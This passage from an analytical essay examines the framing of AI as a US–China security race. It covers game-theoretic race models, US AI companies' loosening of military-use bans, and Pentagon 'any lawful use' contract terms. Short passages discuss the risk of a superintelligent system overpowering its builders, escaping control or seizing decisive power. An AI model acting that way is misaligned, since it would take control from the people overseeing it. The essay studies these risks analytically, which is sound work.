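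But the evidence that China was racing to AGI in 2024 was thin. The Commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", but the passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* is about emerging technologies in general, with each country ahead in some. That is very little evidence that Beijing had a programme to build AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little sign of one. Some Chinese companies wanted AGI, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said so in interviews. But American companies had the same ambition without a government crash programme behind them, so a company's goals are weak evidence of its government's.

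Each side's beliefs about the other matter because of the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its rival feels threatened and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Suppose states A and B must each either hold back a powerful AI system until it is properly tested or race ahead with it. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each result is, with A's score first.

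| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. So A will race if it sees more than a one in three chance that B will, even though it would prefer that both hold back. B then has good reason to race as well, so a government that exaggerates its rival's effort can start the race it fears, which leaves both states with 2 instead of 4.

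If superintelligence really would let the winner dominate everyone else, racing alone might be worth 5 instead of 3. A would then do better by racing whatever B does, getting 5 rather than 4 if B holds back and 2 rather than 0 if B races, so reassurance from B would not help. This is close to the situation that advocates of a crash programme describe.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has reason to attack before the project is finished. A system that could overpower a rival's armed forces could also overpower its builders, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it. Even a system that stays under control would concentrate enough power in a few hands to endanger democracy at home.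 Katzke and Futerman therefore see the problem as one of trust, which states could solve by cooperating if each could verify what the other was doing.

In this example, whether A should race depends heavily on the risk of losing control of the system. Suppose racing brings a one in four chance of losing control, an outcome worth 0 to everyone. The value of racing alone falls from 5 to 3.75, and that of racing together from 2 to 1.5. A should now hold back if it is at least 86% sure that B will. If the chance of losing control is one in two, A needs to be only 40% sure. Two officials who agree completely about China can therefore disagree about racing because one takes loss of control more seriously. The need for 86% confidence also shows why Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on verification, which would be difficult for software.

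*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is harder for advocates of a crash programme to dismiss, because its authors can't easily be called doves. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, but Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, and Alexandr Wang ran the defence contractor Scale AI. Weeks earlier, Scale AI had paid for a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war".

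Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang nevertheless reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect other states to resist it. The United States could hide a laboratory in the desert in 1943, but satellites would spot enormous data centres. China would see the project as an attempt to dominate it and could respond by stealing the model, hacking the training run or, as a last resort, bombing the site. The three think the prospect of such a response already deters every state from trying for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. They would combine this deterrence with measures to keep dangerous models and advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile states, more domestic chip manufacturing and more AI in the armed forces.

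Their scheme has problems too. Sabotage deters only if each state can tell roughly how far along the other is, and a better algorithm is much harder to spot than a data centre. A nervous government might also mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang show that someone can accept nearly all of the threat claim and still oppose the crash programme.

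### Did the audience accept the threat?

Thierry Balzacq, in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), distinguishes moral support, which comes mainly from the public, from formal support, which comes from the institution that can grant what the speaker wants. Congress is that institution for an AGI programme on the scale Aschenbrenner imagined, and it had not funded one by May 2026.

Trump both uses this framing and is an audience for it, and in autumn 2026 he sent mixed signals about AI safety. On 29 September he promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). That same day, however, he signed a voluntary safety accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

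The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board committees to review the results, though they already had some of these measures in place. The signatories said that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center objected that race dynamics were driving developers to make unsafe decisions, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in those dynamics would reduce the risks.

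NPR reported that Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would name someone to oversee the accord after consulting the industry. He said this on the same day he ruled out restrictions on AI.

Trump was also inconsistent about China. At the end of September he said that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". The week before, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump explained his reluctance to cooperate further by saying "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading". He would probably have sounded more worried if he thought national survival depended on the race.

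Most Americans do not seem to regard the AI race as an emergency. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half felt that way about competing with China.

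Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A day earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) had found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. Many Americans evidently accept that AI threatens something vital, but they see the danger as coming from the technology and the people who might misuse it. Their view amounts to a rival securitisation that supports stricter rules.

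The polls do not settle the question. Someone who wants humans to stay in control may also want America to stay ahead, and close to half of adults rate competition with China highly. Officials can also act before the public is persuaded, as they did with torture.

### The same argument for tighter control

The comparison with the atomic bomb does not in itself favour loose rules, because a government that took it literally would leave AI companies with much less freedom than they have now. The army ran the original Manhattan Project, censored its workers' letters and did not tell most of them what the project was for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the US government a near monopoly on nuclear technology, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

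Some advocates of the security view want more control over AI. Aschenbrenner wanted AI laboratories to guard their secrets to near-military standards, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to know where advanced chips are. The title of Trump's June 2026 executive order on model testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, includes both innovation and security as aims.

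Security controls mostly keep spies and enemies from getting a model. They do little about a model that discriminates or misleads its users, and secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to find such faults. The framing is therefore likely to affect the three AI safety norms differently. A ban on weapons work is difficult to defend once officials regard AI as a weapon that a rival may get first, and the Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum on AI prioritized speed. Governments might do more testing of whether a model can help with biological or cyber attacks, because such testing fits a security argument well, but that argument doesn't protect tests for bias. Promises to hold a model back could become stronger or weaker, depending on whether decision-makers are more afraid of the model or of the rival who might build it next.

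## How AI companies loosened their bans on military use

OpenAI dropped its ban on military use on 10 January 2024, five months before Aschenbrenner published his essay. Anthropic, Meta and Google loosened their own limits over the next thirteen months. Their changes ranged from a narrow exception for intelligence analysts to the removal of a whole list of forbidden uses.

### OpenAI removes "military and warfare"

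OpenAI replaced its separate bans on weapons development and on "military and warfare" with a rule telling customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", which gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. The new wording still banned developing weapons and also covered using them, but it dropped the blanket ban on other military work. A supply officer, for example, could probably use ChatGPT to process orders under the new policy, which the old one prohibited on a plain reading.

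It was unclear how much military work OpenAI's ban on harm covered. Niko Felix, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told The Intercept that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property, but declined to say whether the ban covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the wording allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development, narrowly defined. She found it disingenuous to separate the two, because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. Khlaaf objected that the new policy emphasised compliance with the law over safety, and much of what armies do is lawful.

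OpenAI did not announce the change. In the changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the entry for that day still mentions only "clearer" policies and "more service-specific guidance". Felix at first gave readability as the reason, then added in a later email that OpenAI wanted to take on some national security work. The company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. A spokesperson told Verdict that it "was not clear" whether the old ban on military use would have allowed this work.

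OpenAI could have written an exception for the DARPA project, which is a good example of harmless work that a blanket ban might block, and kept the rest of the ban. Calling the edit "clearer" is also odd, because the company's spokesperson would not explain its scope.

### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June, kept the bans on weapons work and battlefield management for users of the company's model, Claude. But it allowed the company to agree different restrictions with "certain governmental customers", to suit their missions and legal powers, if Anthropic judged the safeguards adequate.

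In a public announcement, Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use the exceptions allowed. Selected agencies could use Claude to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. The bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied to these agencies. Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at the second of its AI safety levels, which excluded any model dangerous enough for a higher level.

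Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a later help page, lists what the company considers when it decides whether an agency qualifies:

- whether the model suits the task;
- the agency's legal authority;
- its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic;
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes;
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under.

This was the narrowest and best explained of the four changes. Its weakness is that the clause is much broader than the example. Anthropic could have used it to permit other things, and outsiders would not have seen the contract. Klyman had pointed out this problem with private agreements.

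Meta made a wider exception. Its president of global affairs announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use its Llama models. He named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Some of the uses he described were mundane, such as Oracle's use of Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents and speed up repairs. But Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is clearly military work.

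Clegg did not mention the ban in Meta's own acceptable use policy, though Gizmodo noticed the departure. He wrote that countries should use AI for security ethically and in line with international law, but he named no use that Meta would still refuse these agencies. The ban presumably still applied to everyone else, since Meta needed a second announcement, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), to extend access to friendly governments.

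Clegg's main reason was competition with China. He expected one open-source standard for AI to emerge worldwide, as happened with Linux and Android, and wanted it to be American. Fortune (2024) was sceptical about this appeal to openness, because Llama clearly didn't meet the definition of open source kept by the Open Source Initiative, the steward of the term. If the world built on American open models, it would mostly be using Meta's, so his security argument also served Meta's commercial interests.

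A better argument, which Clegg did not use, is that Meta's ban was more likely to restrain American contractors than Chinese military researchers. Anyone can download Llama, so the ban restrained only people who intended to obey it. According to Gizmodo, the Chinese military had already used the model.

### Google deletes its list

Google's 2018 principles, which it described as "concrete standards", listed four kinds of "AI applications we will not pursue". On 4 February 2025, Google replaced these principles with the much more general *AI Principles*.

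| What Google would not pursue (2018) | Nearest equivalent (2025) |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people | None |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | None, apart from a general promise to promote privacy |
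| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence "to align with user goals, social responsibility", international law and human rights |

Google kept the first item almost unchanged, probably because it had never prohibited much. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) criticized it as vague on the day Google published it. Google removed the two most specific items. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) described what remained of the fourth as "almost meaningless", because Google had replaced a refusal with a promise of due diligence.

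Panke and Petersohn's argument suggests that companies would drop their precise bans and keep the vague ones in weaker form. OpenAI's edit fits this argument less well, because it removed one precise ban, on "military and warfare", but kept another, on weapons.

Google's AI principles no longer ruled out weapons, though the company did not say that it would now build them. Its terms of use still prohibited illegal activity, and it promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law, but many weapons are legal.

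Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, introduced the change in Google's blog post *Responsible AI*, which was mostly about an annual progress report and an updated safety framework. They wrote that Google was "updating" its principles to focus on "three core tenets", and did not mention weapons, surveillance or the deleted list. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

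Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks that companies could follow. They also pointed to a "global competition" for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead". They argued that companies that shared democratic values should help build AI that "supports national security".

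Clegg, Hassabis and Manyika all announced changes without mentioning the limits they were loosening. Such silence is the last of Kutz's signs that a norm is declining. It seems more likely that they expected criticism and did not want to draw attention to the deletions than that they saw nothing left to justify. If so, the norm still had some force.

### From new rules to contracts

In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. In December, less than a year after OpenAI edited its policy, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership on defences against hostile drones. This work was much closer to combat than DARPA's software tools, though OpenAI could still call it defensive.

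In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI said the work would improve administration, health care for service members and cyber defence, and that every use had to comply with its usage policies. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that the contract covered "frontline warfighting operations" as well as back-office functions. The two descriptions can both be accurate, but someone who read only OpenAI's would have had little idea that the contract extended to warfighting. By then OpenAI was also planning projects with the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the defence industry, according to The Washington Times (2025).

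On 14 July the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not specify the missions, although it had earlier expressed interest in intelligence analysis, logistics and campaign planning. Albon also noted that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently produced racist and antisemitic comments after an update.

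Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, including models fine-tuned on the department's data. Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. A year earlier, the company's only published example of an exception was foreign intelligence analysis.

OpenAI has since replaced much of its old ban with a system of approvals. The rules for ordinary customers, in force since 20 November 2026, are in some ways stricter than those of January 2024. They forbid developing, procuring or using any weapon, including conventional ones, and they forbid any national security use without OpenAI's permission. The rules for approved governments are looser. In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI does not rule out offensive military operations, and uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed" but need closer scrutiny.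 OpenAI still refuses to support mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", though it does not require a human to approve each action.

Besides written rules, a model's refusals can limit what customers do. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on documents suggesting that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse requests.

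### Did the companies follow one another?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia invades Ukraine |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 with a ban on military use |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI removes "military and warfare" |
| 6 June 2024 | Anthropic's policy allows exceptions for governments |
| Early November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US national security agencies; Trump wins the presidential election |
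| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 4 February 2025 | Google deletes its list |
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |

The order of events is compatible with a norm cascade, but it would look the same if all four companies had responded separately to the same conditions.

No company cited a rival's new rules as a reason for changing its own, the way the Gambian speaker pointed to Guantánamo. Anthropic wrote about the needs of public servants, Clegg about Chinese models, and Hassabis and Manyika about competition between countries. Companies rarely admit to copying competitors, so their silence is only weak evidence against a cascade.

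The best indirect evidence that rivals' earlier changes influenced Google comes from Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London. In Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, she said Google now felt "comfortable enough" to make such a change in public without facing a significant backlash. If so, the rivals' changes may have helped Google feel that way. Employees who want their company to keep a limit have a weaker case when its main competitors have already loosened theirs, and fewer places to go if they resign. But Schwarz was not surprised by Google's decision, because the company was already supplying cloud services to the US military. It might have made the same decision even if its rivals had done nothing.

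The companies watch each other. When OpenAI defended its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it claimed to have more guardrails than Anthropic and accused other laboratories of having "reduced or removed" theirs. OpenAI would have had little reason to claim it was stricter than its competitors if nobody valued restraint any more. The companies' rules also did not converge. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic restricted domestic surveillance broadly, while OpenAI prohibited only the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which might permit monitoring that the law authorises.

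The value of the contracts doesn't explain much by itself, though money is an obvious common cause. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Google had given up more expected income than that when it let the Project Maven contract lapse. Meta gives Llama away, so its reward would be wider adoption. Companies may well have been looking beyond the first contract to a much larger market. Schwarz thought so, and also thought the military usefulness of AI was still "very much speculative".

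Models had also improved since late 2023, when Hicks thought most of them immature, and by 2025 Google could reasonably call AI a general-purpose technology. This improvement helps explain why the armed forces wanted the models. But no company offered evidence when it changed its rules that its models were now reliable enough for war, so the improvement does not show that the old limits were obsolete. Anthropic treated greater capability as a reason for caution, excluding its most dangerous models from the exceptions.

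The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* mentions China's activities and the war in Ukraine as likely reasons armed forces were adopting AI faster. The war made military AI more visible, and may have made working on it more respectable. But Meta released Llama 2 with a ban on military use seventeen months after the invasion, so the war alone cannot have been enough to make companies drop such bans. None of the companies mentioned Ukraine when they changed their rules.

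The change of administration explains even less. OpenAI's edit came a year before Trump returned to office, Anthropic's exceptions came seven months before, and Meta made its announcement before anyone knew who had won the election. Only Google acted after Trump took office, fifteen days into his term. Fortune's report pointed out the timing and noted that Google's chief executive had attended the inauguration. The new government may have influenced when Google acted, but the other companies had begun to loosen their rules under Biden, whose Pentagon was also keen to adopt AI.

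The most plausible common cause is the Pentagon's demand for commercial models. It offered four companies agreements with the same maximum value, which would give each a reason to loosen its ban without imitating the others. The evidence therefore fits separate responses to the same customer better than a chain of imitation, although Google's decision was probably easier because three competitors had gone first.

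The companies also began citing rival states as a reason late in the sequence. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention China or a race when they changed their rules in the first half of 2024, though Meta and Google cited international competition when they changed theirs. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that democracies needed to keep their technological lead to guard against "authoritarian misuse". A year later, OpenAI said its approach had changed partly because of the "global threat environment". That explanation came two and a half years after OpenAI's original edit, so it is weak evidence of why the company made the edit.

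### Do democracies need these tools?

OpenAI makes the companies' case most fully in its July 2026 principles. It argues that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not authoritarian regimes or "a small group of private actors." It says elected governments need to have access to powerful models and understand them to govern AI well and defend people against it. It also argues that if authoritarian states have such models and democracies do not, the balance of power could shift against human rights and the rule of law.

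OpenAI concedes that powerful AI in the hands of any government can also concentrate power and weaken the checks on it. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses.

This argument is serious because very few companies can build these models. If every leading developer refused military work, an elected government might have to do without something its adversaries had. The argument is weaker as a claim that any particular company has to take part, because a democracy leaves private companies free to turn down work, and the Pentagon had other suppliers, including Microsoft and Palantir. A company could also accept the argument without making its rules vague, by supplying cyber defence and intelligence analysis while publishing a precise list of what it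 won't do.

The claim that the old wording blocked harmless work is reasonable for OpenAI, which had banned all military use, but not for Google, whose 2018 principles already allowed some military work, including training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

Critics also doubted that democratic values would limit what companies sold. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Computer Weekly that Google could now sell products for mass surveillance, for drones built for semi-automated strikes, and for software that speeds up decisions to kill. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had raised a similar concern about OpenAI in January 2024, when AI systems were already being used to target people in Gaza. Both argued that the published rules no longer clearly prohibited supplying such systems, though neither showed that Google or OpenAI had done so under its new rules.

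Schwarz noticed that many technology companies had begun to argue that it was "unethical not to get stuck in" to military AI, which is some evidence that a norm in favor of military work was replacing the norm against it. But in 2024 and 2025 the companies mostly used the argument to defend their own decisions. The Pentagon first punished a developer for keeping its limits on military use in 2026, during its dispute with Anthropic.

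Human Rights Watch doubted that Google had always followed its 2018 principles, but pointed out that employees could at least cite them. In September 2022, Google workers and Palestinian activists cited them in calling on the company to leave Project Nimbus, a contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract but had to defend it, saying that it was for everyday government work and not for "highly sensitive or classified workloads". Employees who object to a weapons contract now have no promise from Google to cite.

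## How "any lawful use" contract terms replaced developers' own limits

In 2025 a developer could sell to the Pentagon and keep its own list of forbidden uses. Anthropic's exceptions for government agencies left its ban on weapons work in place, and OpenAI said everything done under its contract had to comply with its usage policies. In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to end this arrangement.

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order is in a passage meant to clarify "Responsible AI" under the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote there that diversity programmes and "social ideology" had no place in the department, and he objected to models with ideological "tuning"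 that stops them from answering truthfully. He also wrote that the department must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A ban on weapons work has little to do with diversity programmes, but Hegseth treated the two together and so presented a safety limit as one more political preference.

His stated reason was security. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and, seven weeks before the war on Iran began, told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what its operators intend. But he pointed to no new danger and, like Trump, thought the United States was already ahead.

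### Company limits and legal limits

A developer's limit applies whether or not a use is legal. If a company bans weapons work, an army may not use the company's model to design even a lawful weapon. An "any lawful use" term lets the customer do whatever the law allows, so it adds no limit, since the armed forces already have to obey the law.

| | Developer's ban | "Any lawful use" term |
|---|---|---|
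| Who writes the limit | The company | Congress, and the Pentagon where its own policy applies |
| Who first decides what it means | The company's staff | The Pentagon's commanders and lawyers |
| Who enforces it | The company, by blocking requests or ending the contract | The chain of command, Congress and the courts |
| Who can loosen it | The company, unless a contract fixes it | Congress, or the Pentagon for its own policy |

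Courts can overrule the Pentagon's reading of the law, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to bring a case, so the Pentagon's reading will usually prevail. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon as demanding the freedom to use AI products for what its leaders "deem to be" lawful purposes.

### What the Pentagon's own rules require

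The effect of "any lawful use" terms depends largely on what the rules prohibit. For autonomous weapons, the main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It mainly requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not ban such weapons.

The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though software may help to find, identify and track potential targets, prioritize selected targets and decide when to fire. Both kinds need realistic testing and a legal review. Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins,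 and three officials, mostly the same people, must approve it again before the forces can use it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't.

Some weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms by attacking objects such as incoming missiles;
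- supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Hegseth's strategy added a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, possibly including parts of this directive.

The word "appropriate" could cover a commander who checks every target or one who sends drones into an area and lets them choose. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities that dated from 2012. The directive also excludes cyber operations and systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover a language model that analyses intelligence at a headquarters, even if the model's output leads to a strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank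 CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system in its own right, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition.

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026 to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had failed. The next day it published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no automating high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores.

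The first sentence of the published contract allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. This wording differs only slightly from Hegseth's term. The operational requirements are the department's own, and the sentence does not specify which protocols apply.

Under the second sentence, the system will not "independently direct" autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires" human control. OpenAI's red line has no such condition. If no rule requires human control in a particular case, the contract sentence prohibits nothing. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which may be weaker than control, and lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets. The contract sentence also reserves other high-stakes decisions for humans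 only where existing rules already do.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026). That wording is weaker still, because a commander can be responsible for a strike in which a machine chose the target. Altman said the department already "reflects" OpenAI's principles in law and policy. If so, the clause adds little to what OpenAI already had.

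The third sentence requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, as the directive of 25 January 2023 does. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. But only the third sentence gives the directive's date. The sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date, so OpenAI's reading depends on contract language it has not published.

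In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Any changes might loosen or tighten OpenAI's limit in turn. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department was setting deadlines for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare, so the clause is likely to matter in practice.

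The surveillance clauses likewise began by requiring that the handling of private information comply with the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, two intelligence statutes, a presidential order on intelligence and department directives. The contract also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objected that monitoring with almost any constraint would no longer be "unconstrained", and that the government might not regard data that anyone can buy as "private".

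This objection is based on what agencies already do. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data in bulk and did not think it needed a warrant. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that buying such data is lawful, and that using AI to analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, first said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do this. She later conceded that OpenAI could not stop an agency from buying the data, but maintained that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

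On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that addressed much of this criticism. It bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Buying and analysing such data is currently legal, so this clause seems to restrict more than the law does. It is the clearest example in the published text of the kind of limit developers used to set. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

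The amendment still has gaps. It covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so a search for foreign agents that also collected many Americans' records might not violate it. It also opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as banning only what the law already bans. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision. In September OpenAI said its signed agreement reflected its red lines, but it did not quote the clause.

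### Cloud deployment and OpenAI's safeguards

Besides the contract wording, OpenAI relies on running its models only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as computers aboard a drone. It argues that the models therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons. This is a real obstacle for a weapon that has to work when the enemy jams its communications. It is a smaller obstacle for a weapon with a good data link, and it does not stop a headquarters from using the models to help find targets. The directive also defines autonomy by what the operator does, regardless of where the software runs.

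OpenAI also says it has "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from doing certain things. It can run and update classifiers, which are programs that detect forbidden requests. Some of its engineers and safety researchers also have security clearances to work with the government. Together, these measures could protect its red lines better than a written ban because they can stop a use before it happens. Even Transformer accepts that on-site engineers might let OpenAI see more of what the Pentagon does than Anthropic could.

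But if the stack blocks something lawful, the contract appears to give the two sides conflicting rights. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted by Transformer, said the answer depends on contract language that nobody has made public. Trump's June order, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), favours the Pentagon. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the forces depend on. Companies also need the government's knowledge and approval to materially modify such a system. A new filter that blocks some kinds of request could count as any of these. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant temporary exceptions.

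OpenAI's claim to have more guardrails than Anthropic had is therefore plausible for technical safeguards, provided the Pentagon lets the company use them. The claim is doubtful for the written limit on weapons. Neither company's full contract is public, but Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* points out that Anthropic wanted explicit bans that would apply even to uses the government considered legal.

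### A targeting example

Suppose officers at a headquarters ask a model to search drone video for enemy rocket launchers. The model flags 40 vehicles. An officer looks at the images, selects 12 to attack, and asks the model to suggest what order to attack them in. Missiles then home in on those 12.

Directive 3000.09 permits this. The weapons are semi-autonomous because an operator selected every target, while the software only found candidates and ranked the ones the operator chose. They need testing and a legal review but not senior approval.

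Anthropic's 2023 policy barred "battlefield management applications", so it would have prohibited the model's part in this even though the launchers were lawful targets and the officer was careful. The military would have needed a different supplier or a change in Anthropic's terms.

OpenAI's contract allows the use because it is lawful and the model does not "independently direct" anything. OpenAI's red line on autonomous weapons does not cover it. The company could still block the use through its safety stack, and its July 2026 principles call for closer scrutiny of targeting, but the published clauses give it no grounds to object.

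Now suppose the model flags 400 vehicles and the officer approves each after ten seconds, finishing in a little over an hour. The old ban would apply as before. Under the lawful-use term, the Pentagon has to decide whether ten seconds counts as "appropriate" judgment. The directive sets no minimum, and the Pentagon may be under pressure to strike quickly.

If the officer is no longer involved and the system attacks whatever the model flags, the weapon becomes autonomous and needs approval from senior officials unless an exemption or waiver applies. Once they have approved it, the Pentagon could argue that no policy requires human control in this case. OpenAI would then depend on its technical safeguards to enforce its red line.

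### What the released contracts show

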